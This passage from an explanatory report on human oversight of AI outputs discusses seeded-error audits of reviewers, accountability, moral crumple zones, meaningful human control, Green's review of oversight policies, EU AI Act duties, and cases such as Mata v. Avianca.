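√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

and an exact calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 45 to 74 per cent. The hospital can be fairly sure that its analysts miss at least a quarter of errors like these, but not whether they catch most of them.

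A record of approvals can't provide this information. Suppose the record shows that analysts approved 960 of 1,000 forecasts and rejected 40. Each row of this table is consistent with that record.

| Wrong forecasts | Wrong forecasts rejected | Sound forecasts rejected | Wrong forecasts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 35 |

The analysts in the first row are perfect, those in the second miss most errors, and those in the third reject mostly good work. The approval rate is 96 per cent in all three rows. If the hospital plants errors, it knows in advance which forecasts are wrong, so it can tell the analysts in the first row from those in the other two.

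The audit also helps to estimate how many real errors go unnoticed. If the analysts found 12 real errors in the same period and caught 60 per cent of all errors, there were about 20 in total, and about eight went unnoticed. The ends of the interval give a range of four to 15 unnoticed errors, and allowing for chance in the number of real errors would widen it. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

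The overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were wrong calculations and 25 were omissions, such as a missing month of data. If the analysts caught 24 of the wrong calculations but only six of the omissions, the total would still be 30 out of 50. The hospital should then train them to look for what is missing rather than to check arithmetic, which they already do well.

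Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so a low score doesn't prove that AI has made reviewers careless. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) therefore included a comparison with people who worked without AI. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers checked whether each case met a set of requirements. The study counted a reviewer as over-relying on the AI only where she accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that people without AI had got right. Reviewers with AI caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either unassisted people or the AI alone.

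Fifty planted errors are too few to track gradual skill loss. If analysts caught 60 per cent one year and 50 per cent the next, the difference could easily be chance. The hospital would need nearly 390 planted errors each year for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall. At 20 minutes per check, even 50 take about 17 hours of analysts' time, plus the work of writing convincing errors. Small organisations might do better to pool results over several years or share test cases.

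Someone other than the reviewers must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any they miss before anyone acts on them. Reviewers should know that audits take place but not when, because people who expect an error in the next batch will look harder than usual. An audit by itself only measures skill, but it could also give analysts practice if the hospital showed them the 20 errors they missed and gave them a fresh set a few months later. Whether that would improve their work without AI still needs testing.

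## Who is accountable when staff cannot judge the output?

Suppose an audit with planted errors shows that the hospital's analysts rarely notice missing data, but the hospital still has an analyst sign every forecast. In January she signs one that leaves out the closure of the emergency department across town, and patients wait overnight in corridors. Her signature shows who approved the forecast, but the hospital already knew she was unlikely to catch the error.

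In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use "accountability" to mean an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. This is different from deserving blame or having to pay for the damage. The analyst may have to explain herself to her manager even if she did nothing wrong, and the hospital may have to compensate a patient for an error that no individual could have prevented.

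### Does naming a reviewer add any control?

The case against blaming the analyst has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an error only if she had some ability to foresee and prevent it.
2. A reviewer who can't evaluate an output lacks that ability.
3. Naming her as the responsible person therefore shifts blame to her without giving anyone more control.

Step 1 fits most philosophical accounts of responsibility. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, and can decide what to do and carry it out. To oversee a system effectively, she must also want to do the job properly. So a reviewer who knows too little to be responsible for an error can't oversee the system effectively either, however conscientious she is.

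The law is sometimes less demanding. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note that some forms of civil liability require only simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore make the hospital pay even if nobody there could have prevented the error. This can be sensible, because the hospital can insure itself and change its procedures, but it does not justify blaming the analyst.

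People can also be to blame for lacking an ability. A driver who has fallen asleep can't brake, but she may have been wrong to set off exhausted. Similarly, an analyst who skipped training she was offered, or claimed skills she didn't have, is partly responsible for what she then failed to notice.

Step 2 is too strong, because the ability to evaluate comes in degrees. An analyst who can't tell whether a forecasting method is sound may still notice that the data cover 35 months instead of 36. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that people are developing a new kind of expertise in guiding and assessing work they could not do themselves, and in answering for the result. They give examples but do not test the claim. They also accept that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people acquire the necessary judgement.

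A reviewer who can't evaluate an output at all can still refuse to sign it, but this helps only if someone better qualified then looks at it. If she changes outputs at random, she is as likely to spoil any given right output as to correct any given wrong one. Under the review model described earlier, this reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

Step 3 also needs qualifying, because being named may make a reviewer more careful or lead her to demand training. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to encourage attention but warn that it can backfire. A reviewer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a bad output through because she doubts she can justify the override.

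Blame also affects whether managers pay for safeguards. Suppose a £30,000 test would cut the yearly chance of a serious forecasting failure from 20 to 10 per cent, and each failure costs £400,000. The test saves £40,000 a year on average, so a manager whose budget covers the loss should buy it. If other departments cover the loss and the analyst takes the blame, the manager saves £30,000 by not buying the test, and the analyst has no budget to buy it herself.

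The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Naming a reviewer adds no control if she can't judge the output, can't refuse it and can't get help from someone who understands it.

### Answering for the choice to rely on a tool

One reply is that people often rely on things they don't understand and are still accountable for doing so. *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used "intellectual debt" to mean relying on what works without knowing why. Zittrain's example was aspirin, which companies sold for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. Doctors at the time could still be accountable for prescribing it, because experience had shown what it did.

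The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Suppose the hospital's AI has predicted admissions to within five a day in 34 of the last 36 months. A manager who can't follow its method can still expect a larger error about once every 18 months and keep some beds spare. She is answerable if she plans as though the forecast will always be close, but not for failing to predict which month it will be wrong.

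This reply works only if the person had a real choice and relevant evidence. A track record from ordinary months is weak evidence of performance in the January after a neighbouring department closes. The recruiter whose company made greater use of AI a corporate goal had limited freedom to refuse. Clinicians who received alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model couldn't measure its overall error rate, but their hospitals could have. In such cases, whoever chose the tool is usually answerable for relying on it, not whoever reviews its output.

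The accountable person is getting harder to find. O'Sullivan points out that taking on intellectual debt used to involve deliberate decisions, because someone had to acquire a system, fit it into the work and decide what to ask it. Generative AI has made taking on this debt routine. An employee who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot may be the only person who knows that her department relied on AI, and if nobody pressed her to use it, she has to answer for that choice.

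### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The remedy was to lower the nose. However, the aircraft had pitched up so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall.

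American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish notes that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft. In her view, automation has spread control among designers, managers and pilots, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

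It is fair to object that the pilots did make serious mistakes. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, though she thinks the system left them badly placed to use it. Her concept describes blame that is out of proportion to control, but it gives no way to work out how much blame would be proportionate. She also studied public perceptions of blame in a few famous accidents, not legal liability, so her work can't show how often operators are treated unfairly.

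Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while indicating to the operator that it had not delivered the dose. Operators had no way of knowing except from patients who felt pain, and one newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators may therefore be most likely to be blamed unfairly when they seem to have been able to act, because they had a stop button or a signature to withhold, but lacked the knowledge or time to use it well.

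In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. A preliminary official report later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while it was driving the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road at that moment, so she bears some responsibility. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought nobody could do well for long.

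### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person takes too much of the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that sometimes nobody deserves the blame, and he called this a "responsibility gap". A machine that keeps learning after its maker sells it may behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. If responsibility requires prediction and control, neither of them is responsible for what the machine does.

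The gap is smaller than it seems, because people can often foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Developers can't predict which court case a chatbot will invent, but they have known for years that chatbots invent them. Someone who releases or uses a chatbot without guarding against this can be held responsible for that decision. A real gap is more plausible when a system has been reasonably tested and still fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

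Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent such gaps by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they intend their account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
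- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

They do not think a person has control merely because she is "in the loop", since she may have too little information, too few options or no grasp of what the system can do. The hospital's forecast fails the tracking condition because the system doesn't respond to the closure across town, which matters to the team's purpose. The analyst's signature isn't meaningful control either if she signed without understanding what the system had left out.

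People who accept the principle still disagree about when control has to happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven review a debate over weapons in which some writers think careful planning beforehand is enough, while others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. An office that receives hundreds of AI outputs a week can't give each one serious thought, so most of its control has to come from planning, such as testing the system and limiting its uses.

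In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aims to make the account easier for designers to apply, but some difficulties remain. A system may have to respond to conflicting reasons. The hospital's director of surgery wants operations to go ahead, while the ward manager wants spare beds, and the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail. The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy on paper. A company could appoint someone to whom every outcome is traced, and so create another moral crumple zone. Even a well-designed arrangement can fail if the only employee who understood the system leaves.

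### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

Many governments rely on a person to check or make individual decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches.

| Approach | Policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token human check is enough to escape the rule |
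| Preserve human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual components don't reliably improve decisions |

Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and that they move responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when criticised, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

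Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court required warnings about the tool's limitations and relied on judges to exercise discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a tool that may never change a decision has no use. On a narrower reading, the court was deciding only whether the score had harmed Loomis. Even so, it relied on judges to correct for the tool's errors without evidence that they could.

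In place of these policies, Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think the evidence is more mixed. They cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and others in which better design helped. In one design, software produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability. The software decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This made the combined decisions more accurate on certain tasks. The Swedish mammography trial, which finished after Green wrote, also shows that experts and AI can work well together.

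Green accepts that better design might improve oversight but doubts that it could solve the problem, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The institutional oversight he proposes could suffer from the same shortage of expertise, since an agency needs experts to produce the evidence and the public needs experts to evaluate it. It could also do harm by delaying an algorithm that would improve on poor human decisions. His general claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too sweeping, but he is right that a legal requirement for human review is no evidence that the review works.

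### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes three duties that bear on whether reviewers can judge what they approve. In July 2026 the EU reworded one and delayed the other two. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes these changes as the first formal amendments to the Act.

| Duty | Current requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Developers and organisations using AI must take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
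| Article 14, human oversight | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 26, competent overseers | Organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Same dates as Article 14 |

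The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, so organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers explained that the old duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. An employer can now more easily comply by offering a course that teaches its staff little. But even the old duty concerned knowledge of AI, and a reviewer also needs to know the work.

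The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Sterz and colleagues read this as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness, though the Act doesn't specify a detection rate or other measure of effectiveness. Article 26 comes close to two of their own conditions, since competence and training give overseers knowledge, and authority gives them power.

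These two articles were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until the new dates, an employer that assigns oversight to someone who is not competent to do it does not breach Article 26, although other laws may apply.

If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for certain regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well, but it cannot use this power to limit Article 26.

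The hospital's forecast of total admissions probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because it isn't used to decide how to treat individual patients. If so, the Article 4 duty is the only one of the three that covers it, even though a bad forecast could lead the hospital to cancel hundreds of operations.

### Failing to check and being unable to check

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and the other had signed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers kept defending the citations after opposing counsel couldn't find the cases. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

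These lawyers failed to check the output. Anyone with access to a law library can find out whether a decision exists, and a lawyer should also be able to judge whether it supports the legal argument. The lawyers could have foreseen and prevented the error, so the first step in the argument for excusing reviewers does not apply to them.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's report on a system for penalising welfare recipients contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. Its staff could have looked up every reference without any expertise, so this too was mainly a failure to check. But the person who noticed the errors, after the department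 had published the report, was an academic who knew the field, so it may take expertise to suspect that a reference is false.

Responsibility for a wrongful arrest in Detroit is less clear-cut. According to Green, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They could have looked for other evidence before arresting him. But Green reports that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and argues that the chief and the vendors bear more responsibility because they chose to use and supply it.

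Both can be right, because the officers controlled the investigation and the chief controlled the use of the technology. It may also be hard for officers to judge a match by eye. In a London study that Green cites, police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Disciplining an officer for skipping the rest of the investigation is reasonable, but it won't make other officers better at recognising faces.

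The Therac-25 operators could not check because the machine gave them false information. Many reviewers fall between them and the New York lawyers, because they could find an error in 20 minutes but have only 12. Their manager has made adequate checking impossible, though their failure looks like carelessness. To tell whether a reviewer was careless, an investigator should ask what she could have found with the time, information and authority she had.

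### What each party knows and can change

Under Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same risk, provided that each had enough knowledge, power and self-control. But sharing responsibility carelessly can leave nobody answerable, which Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls "the problem of many hands". Making each party responsible for the part it can control helps to avoid this.

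| | Usually knows | Can change | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or reviewer | The case in front of her | Whether to question or refuse an output, if allowed | Checks within her ability, and admitting when she can't judge |
| Manager | Staff's skills, workload and deadlines | Who reviews, and for how long | Giving the work to someone able to do it |
| Employer | Results across many cases, if it collects them | Whether to buy, test, limit or withdraw the system | Relying on the system without adequate evidence |
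| Developer | How the system works and its known weaknesses | The design, warnings and instructions | Avoidable faults and undisclosed limitations |
| Certifier | How the system performed against a standard | Whether to approve it, and for what | Approving more than the tests support |

Developers know most about the system but often little about where it will be used. The amended AI Act is meant to narrow this gap when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system. The second company takes on the developer's legal duties, and the original developer must tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails. But the original developer can avoid having to share this information by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

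Certification can also leave the human role untested. Elish explains that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate doesn't cover how well pilots manage the handover, so when a handover fails, the pilot appears to be the only part that malfunctioned. In the EU, many high-risk systems won't have an outside certifier, because among the listed uses, which include recruitment, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

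Who should be held responsible for the hospital's bad forecast depends on details that the signature doesn't show. If the operations manager knew about the closure and gave the forecast to a graduate who had never built one, the manager is mostly responsible. If an experienced analyst knew about the closure, had time to check and signed without reading, she is mostly responsible. The developer could hardly have known about a closure in one town. But if the software had skipped a missing file without warning anyone, the developer would share the responsibility, because it could have made the software report the missing file.

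The hospital could make the signature more informative by letting analysts choose "unable to judge" as well as "approve" and "reject". Forecasts marked "unable to judge" would go to a manager, who could find an expert, delay the decision or accept the risk in his own name. Analysts may avoid this option if it requires a long explanation, so choosing it should take no more effort than approving.
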